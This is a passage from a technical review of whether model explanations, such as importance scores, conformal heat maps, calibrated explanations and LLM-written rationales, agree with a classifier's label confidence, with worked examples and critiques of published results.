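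The guaranteed minimum can serve as the explanation confidence, and the threshold then limits its gap from the label confidence on every input. At a threshold of 75%, the guaranteed score must lie between 0.75 S and S. A label confidence of 0.98 then gives an explanation confidence between 0.95 and 0.98, and a label confidence of 0.60 gives one between 0.58 and 0.60. The explanation indicates the model's confidence by construction. Neither an attribution method nor the Confidence Indication loss can ensure this. The reader still needs to see the number, since a list of feature values doesn't reveal it.

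A threshold of 100% would close the gap, but often only by listing nearly every feature, which explains little. The guaranteed minimum may also be well below the model's confidence on real inputs that match the explanation, because it allows the remaining features to take any values, including combinations that no real person has. The guarantee also applies only to the model's own probability, which is too high if the model is overconfident.

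So far the method has results only for boosted trees with two labels. Chagas and colleagues expect it to work for neural networks too, but the solver has to account for every possible input, and they report no running times even for trees.

### A chosen level for image explanations

Conformal prediction can give any model a reliable error rate. In its usual form, it outputs a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It first uses the model to score how unusual each calibration example is when paired with its true label. It then finds the cut-off that about 95% of these scores fall within, and for a new input it keeps every label whose score falls within the same cut-off. The guarantee holds if the new input and the calibration examples are exchangeable, which roughly means they come from the same source in no meaningful order. The 95% is an average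 over inputs, so the rate can be higher for easy inputs and lower for hard ones.

Alkhatib and Lowry (2025) apply this to heat maps in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*. They keep the pixels with importance scores above a cut-off as the explanation and replace the rest with a neutral value. For each calibration image, they look for the highest cut-off that doesn't change the model's label. If 95 of 100 calibration images keep their label at a cut-off of 0.20, then 0.20 becomes the cut-off for new images at the 95% level. This calibration needs no true labels, because it compares the model's predictions only with each other.

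Like the 2021 version of sufficiency, the level applies only to whether the label stays the same, not to its probability. The level is also the same for every image, so a prediction at 0.55 and one at 0.99 both come with "95%". A reader could easily mistake this for the model's confidence. The calibration step could instead require the probability to fall by no more than, say, 0.05. That would extend the level to label confidence, but Alkhatib and Lowry didn't try it.

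They tested five attribution methods on six image datasets. The best was FastSHAP, a network that learns to estimate Shapley values in a single step. These are its results at the 95% level, with the explanation made up either of patches of similar neighbouring pixels or of single pixels:

| Dataset | Patches: area kept | Patches: label survives | Pixels: area kept | Pixels: label survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
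| Animals 10 | 24% | 93.0% | 30% | 86.9% |
| Dogs and Cats | 36% | 94.9% | 19% | 88.7% |
| Imagenette | 37% | 96.0% | 37% | 84.8% |
| Flowers 102 | 95% | 92.7% | 99.6% | 98.1% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 57% | 90.5% | 82% | 87.6% |

(The sixth dataset contains playing cards. Its published survival rates are unreliable, because the same values appear in two tables that measure different things.)

Images kept their label less often than guaranteed in eight of these ten cases. On Animals 10, with 3,900 test images, a shortfall of eight points is too large to be chance. A gap in the proof may explain the shortfall. The calibration step finds the *highest* cut-off at which an image keeps its label. The proof appears to assume that the image also keeps its label at every lower cut-off, where more pixels are visible, but it may not. For example, the model may recognise a dog from its face alone but change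 the label when part of a patterned sofa comes back into view. Scattered single pixels probably make such reversals more likely, which would fit the lower rates in the right-hand column.

A high survival rate can also be trivial if the explanation covers most of the image. With KernelSHAP, a slower way of estimating Shapley values, the label survived for 95.7% of Animals 10 images when the explanation used patches, but the explanation covered 94.5% of the image on average. On Imagenette, raising the level for FastSHAP from 85% to 99% enlarged the region from 23% of the image to 59%. A stronger guarantee therefore requires a larger region, much as it requires more features in an abductive explanation.

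### Explaining the uncertainty itself

The methods so far explain the label. Another approach divides an uncertainty score among the features to explain why the model is uncertain.

Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, do this with a method called egRUE. A classifier first compresses a patient's data into a smaller set of numbers and predicts the label from those. Wang and colleagues train an additional network, a decoder, to reconstruct the original data from the same numbers. It should reconstruct patients like those in the training data well and unusual patients badly. For feature j with value x_j, reconstructed value x̂_j and weight ω_j, the uncertainty is

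$$u = \sum_j \omega_j\,|x_j - \hat{x}_j|$$

The weights are absolute importance scores for the prediction, rescaled to add up to 1, so a badly reconstructed feature matters only if the model relies on it. A feature with a reconstruction error of 0.80 and a weight of 0.60 would add 0.48 to the total.

In the paper's example, a model wrongly predicts lung cancer for a 71-year-old man who smokes and drinks but is otherwise healthy. The uncertainty is 0.916, of which smoking contributes 0.48, sex 0.24, alcohol 0.11 and age 0.07. An oncologist commented that "smoker: yes" is too coarse and that one would need to know how much the man smokes. This is sensible medical advice, but the score doesn't establish that a finer measurement would make the prediction more certain. A large error means that the decoder couldn't recover the value from the compressed data.

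The parts add up to the total, so a reader can recover the uncertainty from the explanation, just as they can recover the model's output from complete importance scores. But label confidence expresses a different kind of uncertainty. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026), a framework for evaluating such explanations, separates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge or data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the data and which more data cannot reduce. Reconstruction error mainly indicates the epistemic kind. A typical patient on the borderline between two diagnoses may have a low egRUE score and a label confidence of 0.51, while an unusual patient may have a high score and a label confidence of 0.99.

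The experiments fit this distinction. On lung cancer data, egRUE separated wrong predictions from right ones only slightly better than entropy, a measure computed from the label probabilities (AUROC 0.835 against 0.814). On colorectal cancer data, the two tied at 0.812. The advantage was much larger for inputs unlike the training data. For a classifier of retinal scans, egRUE distinguished familiar scans from scans of unfamiliar conditions with an AUROC of 0.977, against 0.386 for entropy. It also flagged scans of familiar conditions from another source (0.961 against 0.674), so it may partly be detecting a different image style rather than a harder diagnosis.

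Wang and colleagues also prove that the prediction error always lies between two fixed multiples of the uncertainty score. The proof assumes invertible weights and linear activations, so it covers only networks that compute a linear function, however many layers they have. The result also can't hold for real diagnoses in general. It implies that the model is never wrong about a patient whose data the decoder reconstructs perfectly, but two patients with identical data can have different outcomes.

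### Printing a calibrated probability

*Calibrated Explanations* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2023) takes the most direct approach by including the label's calibrated probability in the explanation, along with an interval that shows how certain that probability is.

The correction uses a technique named Venn-Abers, which needs calibration data with true labels. It adds the new input to these data twice, once as a negative and once as a positive example. Each time it fits a step function that turns the model's score into a probability and never falls as the score rises. The two functions give two probabilities for the new input, p₀ and p₁, which form the interval. A single value, if one is needed, is

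$$p = \frac{p_1}{1 - p_0 + p_1}$$

Suppose the new input falls on a step with nine calibration inputs, six of them positive. Counting it as negative gives p₀ = 6/10 = 0.60, and counting it as positive gives p₁ = 7/10 = 0.70, so p is 0.64. With 99 inputs on the step, 66 of them positive, the interval would run from 0.66 to 0.67. The interval's width therefore shows how much evidence supports the probability, which is what Molnar wanted to know about his two patients with the same 4% risk.

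*Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (2024) notes that Venn-Abers predictions are valid as long as the examples are exchangeable. More precisely, the calibrated value is p₀ if the true label is negative and p₁ if it is positive, and nobody knows in advance which applies. This is unimportant when the interval between p₀ and p₁ is narrow.

A feature's importance score is the calibrated probability minus the average calibrated probability after changing that feature. In the paper's example, a patient's probability of diabetes is about 0.6. The rule "glucose above 106.5" has a score of 0.11, so with lower glucose the probability would average about 0.49. Young age and few pregnancies each lower the probability by about 0.07. The interval for blood pressure includes zero, so blood pressure may have no effect. Because the method changes one feature at a time, it can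 underrate a feature when others carry the same information, as occlusion can. Its scores also don't add up to the probability, though this matters less when the explanation shows the probability anyway.

The guarantee doesn't cover the feature scores, because they depend on altered patient records, which don't come from the same source as the calibration data. The scores' intervals also leave out the uncertainty of the original prediction, because the subtraction uses the single number p for that prediction.

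Löfström and colleagues tested the method on 25 datasets with two labels. With the same model and calibration data, repeated explanations were identical apart from rounding, so the method avoids the sampling noise that affects LIME and SHAP. When they retrained the model on resampled data, the score of the most influential feature had an average variance of 0.015 for boosted trees and 0.012 for random forests, compared with 0.016 for the models' own probabilities. They call this fairly robust, but a variance of 0.015 is a standard deviation of 0.12. That is about the size of the glucose score in the example, so a different sample of patients could have doubled that score or removed it.

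This approach also differs in aim from Confidence Indication, which requires an explanation to reflect the model's confidence even when that confidence is wrong. Löfström and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation of a badly calibrated model is more likely to do harm than good. If the model's own probability is 0.95 and the corrected one is 0.80, their explanation describes the 0.80. The corrected number is more useful to a doctor, but it hides the model's overconfidence from an engineer who wants to find out what the model computes.

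Löfström, Löfström and Johansson (2024) later extended the method to more than two labels in *Calibrated Explanations for Multi-class*, and *Calibrated Explanations for Regression* extends it to numerical predictions. On the software's web page, *calibrated explanations*, the developers describe a filter for counterfactual explanations that keeps a suggested change only if the whole interval after the change lies on the other side of the decision threshold. If a change would raise a loan applicant's probability of approval to between 0.45 and 0.65, the filter drops the suggestion, because the model might still reject the loan.

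### Using explanations to correct label confidence

Explanations can also help correct a model's confidence. CME, the 2022 method of Li, Hu and Chen from the previous section, does this by using importance scores during training. Ye and Durrett (2022) left the model unchanged. According to *CATfOOD* (2023), they improved a black-box model's calibration on unfamiliar data with hand-designed features computed from its explanations. *CATfOOD* builds on this work by training small question-answering language models on counterfactual examples (altered versions of existing questions and answers) and examining which characteristics of the resulting explanations help with calibration.

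For example, the importance scores might show that a question-answering model usually relies on the names in a question when it is right and on common words such as "the" when it is wrong. A second, smaller model could learn this pattern from examples with known answers and then lower the first model's confidence in a new answer from 0.95 to 0.70 when "the" has the highest score.

The useful information has to come from *which* words have high scores, because if the scores are complete, their total only repeats the model's output, which the second model already has. An explanation could therefore have perfect Confidence Indication and still be useless for correcting the confidence. The null result of the 2026 chest X-ray study is a reason for caution.

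Correcting the label confidence can also create a new confidence gap. If the explanation's strength matched the original confidence of 0.95, it is too strong for the corrected 0.70 unless someone adjusts its scores too.

### Guarantees, costs and models

| Method | Guarantee | Main cost | Models in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-aware abductive explanations | Minimum model confidence for every matching input | Longer explanations, repeated optimisation | Boosted trees with two labels |
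| Conformal explainers | Label survives at a chosen rate, if extra pixels never change it | Calibration images, larger regions | ResNet-50 image classifiers |
| egRUE | None for ordinary nonlinear networks | An additional decoder | Classifiers of medical records and images |
| Calibrated Explanations | Calibrated probability for exchangeable data, but not calibrated feature scores | Labelled calibration data | Random forests and boosted trees |
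| Correction from explanations | None | Labelled examples, an explanation for each prediction | Small language models |

Only confidence-aware abductive explanations guarantee anything about the model's probability on an individual input, and only Calibrated Explanations guarantee a link to how often the label is right. The two could be combined. A calibration function that never reverses the order of the scores would map the lowest score among the matching inputs to their lowest calibrated probability. The explanation could then include a minimum probability that accounts for the model's overconfidence, although calibration is a property of groups of real inputs and the lowest-scoring input may never occur.

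## What does a match or a mismatch reveal about the model?

A match between label confidence and explanation confidence shows only that two numbers agree, not that the model used the highlighted words. A mismatch can reveal more, but only after further tests, because different faults can produce the same gap and some gaps involve no fault.

### Agreement proves little

Random scores multiplied by the label confidence would follow the model's confidence without explaining anything, since the highest score might fall on an irrelevant word such as "hours". If each review's random scores add up to 1 before the multiplication, and the scores for the other label are the same with the signs reversed, the totals rank all predictions in order of label confidence, with a Spearman's ρ of +1. The regression in the 2020 measure could also recover the label confidence to within a few hundredths.

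A good explanation can also disagree with the model's confidence. For example, a linear classifier might give a blank text log-odds of 0 and add 0.03 for each of 100 words in a review. The log-odds are then 3.0 and the label confidence is 0.95. A faithful explanation gives each of these words 0.03, so its heat map is almost blank. If the words are spread evenly over 20 sentences, any one sentence alone yields a probability of only 0.54. Using that probability as the explanation confidence gives a gap of 0.41. The explanation is still exactly right, because no single sentence is strong evidence.

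The mismatch here depends on the measure, because the contrast summed over all the words would agree with the label confidence. Penalizing the gap between the label confidence and the top sentence's score would push one sentence's score towards 0.95 and make an accurate explanation misleading.

A label and its explanation can match in confidence but disagree in content, as with a film review in the 2021 paper by Atanasova and colleagues. The reviewer praises some films that "calibrated my creativity as a child" and calls their special effects astonishing. The model trained without the Confidence Indication loss labels the review "negative" with a confidence of 0.99, while the model trained with it gives the correct label, "positive", with the same confidence. Both models select the same sentence of praise as their evidence.

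The paper doesn't give the sentence's score. If it was 0.99 in both models, the direct gap was zero for both the wrong label and the right one. Since the scores are specific to a label, the first model ranked this praise as its best evidence for "negative". It may have misread the sentence or taken the label from the rest of the review. Giving the model the sentence alone would help to tell which. If it then predicts "positive", the rest of the review must have produced "negative".

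The second explanation is plausible for film reviews in general. The model without added penalties kept its label on 94.8% of reviews when given only the selected sentences and on 92.2% when given only the rest of the text, so the selected sentences were usually enough for the label but rarely necessary.

Atanasova and colleagues present the changed label as a side effect of adjusting both confidences during training. One review can't establish that, because the two models come from separate training runs, and any two runs can disagree about a few reviews.

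### A confident label with weak evidence

In another example from the same paper, the model is given the false FEVER claim that the actress Zoey Deutch did not portray Rosemarie Hathaway in *Vampire Academy*. The model labels it "refuted" with a confidence of 0.99. As evidence, it selects a sentence that gives her full name and date of birth and says she is an American actress. This sentence doesn't refute the claim, whatever score the model gave it. At least four things could explain such a prediction.

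The model may rely on a shortcut outside the highlighted text, a cue that often occurs with the right label but isn't a reason for it. The words "did not" would be such a cue if most claims containing them in the training data were false. Deleting the document is a rough test. A sharper test is to edit the document so that the claim becomes true, such as by giving the role to another actress. If the model still predicts "refuted" with 0.99 confidence, its label doesn't depend on the evidence.

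The evidence may instead be spread thinly across the document, as in the review with 100 weak cues. Deleting random sentences should then lower the label confidence gradually, with the drop depending mostly on how many sentences are deleted. An attribution method with the completeness property would also give many small scores that add up to a large total. This cause is unlikely for the claim about Deutch, since one sentence in the document settles it.

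A poor explanation method may have missed evidence that the model used. One can test for this by computing a second explanation with another method and deleting the top words of each in turn. If the confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.60 without the second method's words, but only to 0.97 without the first's, the first method failed. For the claim about Deutch, the model trained with the Faithfulness loss selected the sentence that names her role, with no change in label or confidence. Perhaps both models used that sentence and only the second included it in its explanation, but the result would be the same if both had based the label on "did not".

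Finally, a confident label with a weak explanation may mean that the model is overconfident. Comparing the average confidence of many such predictions with their accuracy would test this.

Overconfidence alone doesn't necessarily make a model's label confidence differ from its explanation confidence, because complete importance scores grow with the model's output. It can make them differ when the explanation confidence comes from a separately trained output, such as the probability with which the 2021 model selects a sentence.

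### The 2021 model without its evidence

Atanasova and colleagues tested for shortcuts by withholding the documents. They trained their models on complete inputs, then gave them only the claim (FEVER) or only the question and proposed answer (MultiRC). The correct label always depends on the document, so a model without shortcuts should do little better than guess. These are the results without the documents:

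| Training | FEVER: F1 | FEVER: accuracy | MultiRC: F1 | MultiRC: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added penalty | 75.6 | 75.7% | 59.4 | 63.5% |
| Confidence Indication | 73.2 | 73.7% | 49.7 | 60.1% |
| Faithfulness | 73.4 | 73.9% | 57.8 | 61.4% |
| Data Consistency | 68.2 | 75.6% | 54.5 | 61.3% |
| All three | 73.5 | 73.8% | 59.0 | 61.0% |

With the documents, the model without added penalties had an F1 of 89.3 on FEVER and 71.0 on MultiRC. On FEVER, its accuracy therefore fell from 89.4% to 75.7%. Guessing between two labels would give about 50%, so roughly two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing survived without any evidence. (The paper's own "random" baseline has an accuracy of 37% on FEVER and 32% on MultiRC, which is too low for random guessing between two labels and makes the models look better than they are.)

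A model could have no confidence gap even if it labelled a claim from its wording alone, as long as it had 0.99 confidence in the label and also gave the best sentence in the document a score of 0.99. On FEVER, training with the Confidence Indication loss halved the average gap, but the model still labelled 73.7% of the claims correctly without a document.

After training with the penalties, the models score lower without the documents, which Atanasova and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models rely more on them. On FEVER, the figures hardly support this for the Confidence Indication loss. It lowered F1 by 2.4 points without the document, but also by 1.4 points, to 87.9, with it. The document raised F1 by 13.7 points before the loss was added and by 14.7 after, and F1 with the document varies by a whole point between training runs. Most of the fall in F1 without the document may just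 reflect a slightly worse model.

Their reading fits MultiRC better. The Confidence Indication loss barely changed F1 with the document (70.6), but F1 without the document fell by almost ten points. Accuracy fell much less, from 63.5% to 60.1%. F1 here is the average of the two labels' F1 scores, so it drops sharply when a model rarely predicts one of them.

Suppose 57 of the proposed answers to 100 questions are wrong and 43 are right. A model that correctly identifies 48 of the wrong answers and 16 of the right ones has an accuracy of 64% and an F1 of 60. A model that correctly identifies 52 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones has an accuracy of 60% and an F1 of 50. These figures are close to the published ones. The main difference between the models is that the second rejects 87 answers and the first only 75.

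A model that rejects an answer when it has no document to support it may have learned to look for evidence, which would be sensible. But training may only have moved its default label. The results for the model trained with all three penalties make this second explanation harder to dismiss. Without the document, its accuracy on MultiRC was 61.0%, close to that of the Confidence Indication model, but its F1 was 59.0, almost the same as without any penalty. F1 can therefore move by nine points while accuracy hardly changes.

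Label confidence without the document would be more informative than either score. If a model rejects an answer when the document is missing, a confidence of 0.55 rather than 0.95 shows that its confidence reflects the missing information. The paper reports only how often the labels were right.

The Data Consistency result on FEVER also needs checking. F1 and accuracy are close in the other rows, which suggests that the two labels are about equally common. If they are, an accuracy of 75.6% can't occur with an F1 below 74. The published F1 is 68.2, so one of the two numbers is probably an error. Atanasova and colleagues consider Data Consistency and Confidence Indication the most promising remedies for shortcuts, and for FEVER they base that judgement partly on this row.

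### Confidence that survives deletion

Another weakness of withholding the document as a test is that the training data never included a claim on its own. A classifier may be confident on such an input simply because it wasn't trained to give low confidence there.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) had already made this problem well known in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. They repeatedly removed the word with the lowest importance score from an input and recomputed the scores, for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. This should leave the important words. They tried it on answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), answering questions about a picture (VQA), and judging sentence pairs (SNLI). They shortened only the question in the first two tasks and only the second sentence in SNLI.

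On SQuAD, the procedure reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the word "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. A search for the shortest possible versions cut the average length to between 1.5 and 2.3 words on the three tasks. Label confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA.

People did much worse with the shortened inputs on SQuAD, where their score fell from 81 to 32, and on VQA, where their accuracy fell from 76% to 41%. On SNLI, their accuracy fell from 76% to 28% when the second sentence followed from the first, but only from 55% to 53% when it neither followed from nor contradicted the first. The conclusion that the shortened inputs support no label is therefore too strong for some SNLI examples.

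In another example, a paragraph mentions where two American football teams trained, and the question asks where the Broncos did. "Broncos" has the lowest importance score, so the reduction removes it first. Without it, nobody could know which team the question is about, but the model's confidence stays at about 0.9 as more words are removed, down to "Where did practice Super?" It falls to 0.40 when "Where" is removed too. The low score for "Broncos" correctly explained a bad model, which would have named the same place whichever team the question mentioned.

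Feng and colleagues attribute these results to overconfidence, since ordinary training never asks a model to be unsure about nonsense. As a remedy, they continued training with the shortened inputs x̃ and maximised

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} \mathbb{H}\big(f(y \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

The first term rewards a high probability for the correct label. The second, weighted by λ, rewards high entropy ℍ (evenly spread probabilities) on the shortened inputs. Accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changed. The shortest inputs that preserved the answer grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words on SQuAD, but only from 1.5 to 2.2 on SNLI and from 2.3 to 2.9 on VQA.

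The procedure searches only for fragments that keep the answer. A sentence of ten words has more than a thousand possible fragments, so finding one that works doesn't mean the model is confident on most of them. Still, a deletion test can fail in the way these examples do. High confidence after a deletion could mean that the deleted words were irrelevant, or that the model can't become unsure. Editing the document so that the correct label changes avoids this ambiguity, because the new input is as complete as the old one.

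### Strong evidence with an unsure label

The opposite mismatch has a different set of likely causes:

| Possible cause | Test | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The input contains strong evidence for both labels | Delete the strongest evidence for the other label | Label confidence rises |
| The scores measure relevance and not support | Compare the sentence's scores for the two labels | Both scores are high |
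| The model didn't use the highlighted evidence | Delete it | Label confidence barely changes |
| The display rescaled weak scores | Look at the original scores | Even the highest is small |
| The model is underconfident | Compare accuracy with average confidence on many such predictions | Accuracy is clearly higher |

When the evidence conflicts, as in the invented review with superb acting and a dreadful script, the mismatch accurately reflects the input. Removing it would mean either hiding a good reason or making the model too sure of its label. A better explanation would also show the evidence for the other label, so the reader could see why the model is unsure.

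Relevance scores can also be high when label confidence is low. A sentence that gives a film's release date is clearly relevant to a claim about that date, even if the model can't tell whether the two dates match. The two causes are easy to confuse because they produce the same mismatch, but showing the model the sentence by itself separates them. The model would confidently label "The acting is superb" as "positive" on its own, while the sentence with the date would leave it as unsure as before.

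The third test needs care, for the reason Feng and colleagues gave. If the label confidence stays at 0.55 after the deletion, the model may have ignored the evidence. But in the conflicting review, deleting both opinions would also leave the confidence near 0.50, even if the model used both, because their effects cancel out. Deleting one piece of evidence at a time avoids this problem.

### Are explanations less reliable when the model is unsure?

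If explanations were less reliable when the model was less confident in its label, low label confidence could serve as a warning about the explanation as well as the label. Relevant studies use "reliable" in different senses. It can mean that a second run gives the same explanation, that a similar input gets a similar one, or that the explanation matches the words or areas that people would mark.

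Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times on each input, using four tabular datasets and five types of model, and compared the ten possible pairs of explanations for each prediction. Uncertain predictions generally had less stable explanations, with exceptions on GMSC, the larger of their two credit datasets.

The instability varies widely between datasets. For a Transformer adapted to tabular data, the five runs differed on the most important feature for 8% of the applicants in German Credit (the smaller credit dataset), 11% of the patients in a diabetes dataset and 68% of the borrowers in GMSC. More computation reduces the instability. On GMSC, the share of pairs whose top three features differed fell from 49% with 100 background rows to 19% with 1,600.

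The rejected loan applicant in the paper's opening example is from the German Credit dataset. The model confidently predicted that this person was a bad risk, with a probability of 0.94. But no feature ranked in the top three in more than three of the five runs. The applicant's savings ranked anywhere from first to fourth, and the number of existing credits anywhere from second to eleventh.

This case shows that high label confidence doesn't guarantee a stable explanation, but it isn't typical. Rankings disagree this much only 0.2% of the time in the random model that Hwang and colleagues use for comparison. The median applicant in the same dataset had three stable features.

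Similar inputs are the concern of *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*. For each input x, it draws 30 nearby points x′ and finds the largest change in the SHAP scores φ relative to the change in the input:

$$L(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert_2}{\lVert x - x' \rVert_2}$$

A high value of L means the explanation is fragile. The study computes the rank correlation between L and the model's aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from overlapping classes in the data. It covers ten small public datasets and three ways of estimating the uncertainty, and averages each correlation over 100 runs.

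Of the 30 correlations, 27 are positive, so explanations tended to be more fragile where the classes overlapped. Most are modest. They range from 0.14 to 0.56 when the overlap is estimated from the average entropy of the trees in a random forest. The three negative correlations (−0.31, −0.30 and −0.15) all come from estimating the overlap from an input's nearest neighbours.

The study repeated the comparison without the 30% of inputs that had the highest epistemic uncertainty, where the model lacked data. With the estimate from neighbours, the correlation on a dataset of wines rose from −0.31 to 0.52. With the random forest, however, the correlation fell on five of the ten datasets, including from 0.56 to 0.17 on a dataset of irises. It is reasonable to distrust an explanation when epistemic uncertainty is high, but these figures don't show that removing such inputs always clarifies the relation.

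This kind of fragility also doesn't make an explanation wrong. A model's probability changes fastest when the model is unsure, because of the factor p(1 − p), and complete scores for the probability have to change with it. An accurate explanation should therefore be more sensitive near 0.50 than near 0.99. Some of the positive correlations may come from this arithmetic rather than a defect in SHAP.

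*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) found that Grad-CAM, a gradient-based heat map for images, located disease better when the model was more confident. The study tested seven heat-map methods on ten conditions, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. Grad-CAM fell furthest short of the human benchmark on abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes. This suggests that confidence predicts a good heat map without causing it, because large, obvious abnormalities are probably easy both to diagnose with confidence and to cover with a heat map.

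The results for text are less consistent. Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, compared uncertainty with plausibility, the agreement between the words an explanation method ranks highest and the words annotators marked. They trained five language models, including BERT and GPT-2, on each of three tasks and explained the correct predictions with four gradient methods. They also added seven kinds of noise to the texts, including typing errors, synonyms and blanked-out words.

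These are the ranges of the rank correlations between uncertainty and plausibility, over all models, methods and both of their uncertainty measures. A negative value means that explanations looked worse to people when the model was less sure:

| Dataset | Original texts | With noisy texts included |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | −0.37 to 0.12 | −0.38 to 0.00 |
| SemEval (tweets) | 0.18 to 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
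| HateXplain (hate speech) | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.10 to 0.45 |

Only the film reviews show the expected pattern, and the correlation is weak. Their test set has just 62 annotated sentences, so chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.2 in either direction on the original texts. On tweets and hate speech, with more than 1,000 test texts each, explanations were *more* plausible when the model was less sure.

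Marjanović and colleagues suggest that models trained on messy text from social media learn to pick out the important words even when they are uncertain. The result could also be due to the number of words annotators marked, which affects the plausibility score. In a post of 20 words, a random ranking gets an average score of about 0.22 if annotators marked two words and 0.57 if they marked ten. If annotators marked more words in the posts where the models were less certain, uncertainty and plausibility would be positively correlated even if the explanations were no better. Subtracting the score of a random ranking from each post's plausibility score would show whether this happened.

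Some of the table's entries for OPT, one of the five models, also look doubtful. For two pairs of explanation methods, both methods in each pair have the same correlations to three decimal places on every dataset, which is unlikely to happen by chance if the methods differ. However, the positive results on social media also hold for the other four models.

Marjanović and colleagues also ask whether an unstable explanation can reveal a problem that the model's confidence doesn't. When they replaced letters with numbers and symbols, as in "@r7fu1" for "artful", BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell steeply, but its uncertainty hardly rose. However, three of the four explanation methods produced heat maps that differed more from the originals under this noise than under synonym replacement, which reduced accuracy less. An unstable heat map could therefore be a warning sign when label confidence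 stays high. So far the evidence compares averages across kinds of noise, so it doesn't establish that instability would identify which individual predictions are wrong.

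## Does the question carry over to language models that write their explanations?

A language model can write its answer, its explanation and its confidence in one piece of text. The question of agreement still applies, but both the confidence in the answer and the confidence of the explanation can now be defined in several ways. Written explanations lack the arithmetic link that complete importance scores have to the label confidence, because nothing in them has to sum to the model's output.

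### Five signals in one answer

The closest equivalent to label confidence is the probability of the answer token, the word or letter that states the answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute it in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* by applying softmax to the logits of only the permitted answers, such as A, B, C and D.

Open-ended questions have no fixed list of answers, so researchers often sample several answers from the model and measure how well they agree. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) define a model's confidence in an answer as the share of the model's sampled answers that don't contradict that answer.

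Stated confidence is a number or phrase, such as "90%", that the model writes to describe how confident it is. The model generates it like any other text, so it needn't match either of the first two signals.

Tone is how certain the explanation sounds. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes work that separates explicit markers, such as "I'm not sure", from implicit ones, such as added detail. Eikema and colleagues use research on how people interpret phrases to convert them into probabilities. "Possible" stands for 0.40 to 0.55, "very likely" for 0.80 to 0.90, and "certain" for anything above 0.90.

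A user can ask the model to write an importance score next to each word of the input. The model generates these scores as text, unlike an attribution method's scores.

Suppose a language model reads the conflicting review, with its superb acting and dreadful script, and writes an explanation before its label. In six of ten samples it dwells on the acting and concludes "positive". In the other four it dwells on the script and concludes "negative". After each explanation, it gives the label it has argued for a probability of 0.98. Over all explanations e, the probability of label y for the review x is

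$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_e p(e \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, e)$$

which for "positive" is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.02 ≈ 0.60. A user who asks only once might receive an answer with these signals:

| Signal | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Probability of the token "positive", after the explanation | 0.98 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.60 |
| Stated confidence | 90% |
| Tone of "The superb acting clearly carries the film" | about 0.95 |
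| Self-assigned scores | "superb" +0.8, "dreadful" −0.7, total +0.1 |

The confidence implied by the explanation's tone matches the answer token's probability but is 0.35 higher than the agreement among samples. The token's probability is so high because the explanation has already determined the answer. Unlike an attribution method's scores, an explanation written before the answer is part of the input to it.

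### First attempts in 2023

In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to label 100 sentences from film reviews, score every word from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and state a confidence from 0 to 1. One prompt asked for the scores first and another asked for the label first. Accuracy was 85% with the scores first, 88% with the label first, and 92% without any explanation. The difference between the two orders is only three sentences out of 100.

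ChatGPT's word scores were coarse. Sentences averaged 18.2 words but only 2.72 distinct scores when ChatGPT gave the scores before the label, and 5.69 when it gave the label first. When given worked examples with finer scores, ChatGPT copied scores from them. For instance, "great" had a score of 0.825 in one example, and ChatGPT gave it the same score in a new sentence.

The published examples also show that such scores can fail to add up to the answer. One example is a sentence saying that it's never a good sign when the star of a film spends all of it in a coma. ChatGPT gave "never" −0.5 and "coma" −0.7, but "good" +0.8 and "sign" +0.6. All the scores add up to +2.3, yet ChatGPT then labeled the sentence "negative", with a stated confidence of 0.70. With a complete attribution method, a positive total could accompany a negative label only if the model's baseline output for blank text were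 strongly negative.

Huang and colleagues found ChatGPT's scores about as faithful as LIME's. When ChatGPT gave the scores before the label, comprehensiveness was 0.19 for its scores and 0.17 for LIME's. When it gave the label first, both were 0.27. But they had no access to token probabilities, so they used ChatGPT's stated confidence as the model's output, and that confidence barely changed when the input did. With the scores first, deleting a single word left it unchanged for 82.6% of words. It was still 0.80 after one sentence was cut to "One of the , movies ." Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may not be sensitive enough to tell good explanations from bad ones. The study also can't measure a confidence gap in the earlier sense, because both sides of the comparison are text that ChatGPT wrote.

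Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, asked how certain a model's explanation is. They tested InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on maths and common-sense questions, 100 from each of five datasets. In one prompt, they asked the model for word scores that add up to 100 and for its certainty about those scores. As with normalised importance scores, the total can't reflect confidence because it is fixed. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) also fixes the total, instructing GPT-5-mini to write scores that add up to exactly 1.

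In the paper's example, Jake has 17 peaches, 11 fewer than Steven, and the question is how many Steven has. The model correctly answers 28. Its explanation gives scores of 20 to "Jake", 20 to "Steven" and 60 to "peaches", with a certainty of 100%. It gives no score to 17 or 11, although the answer is their sum.

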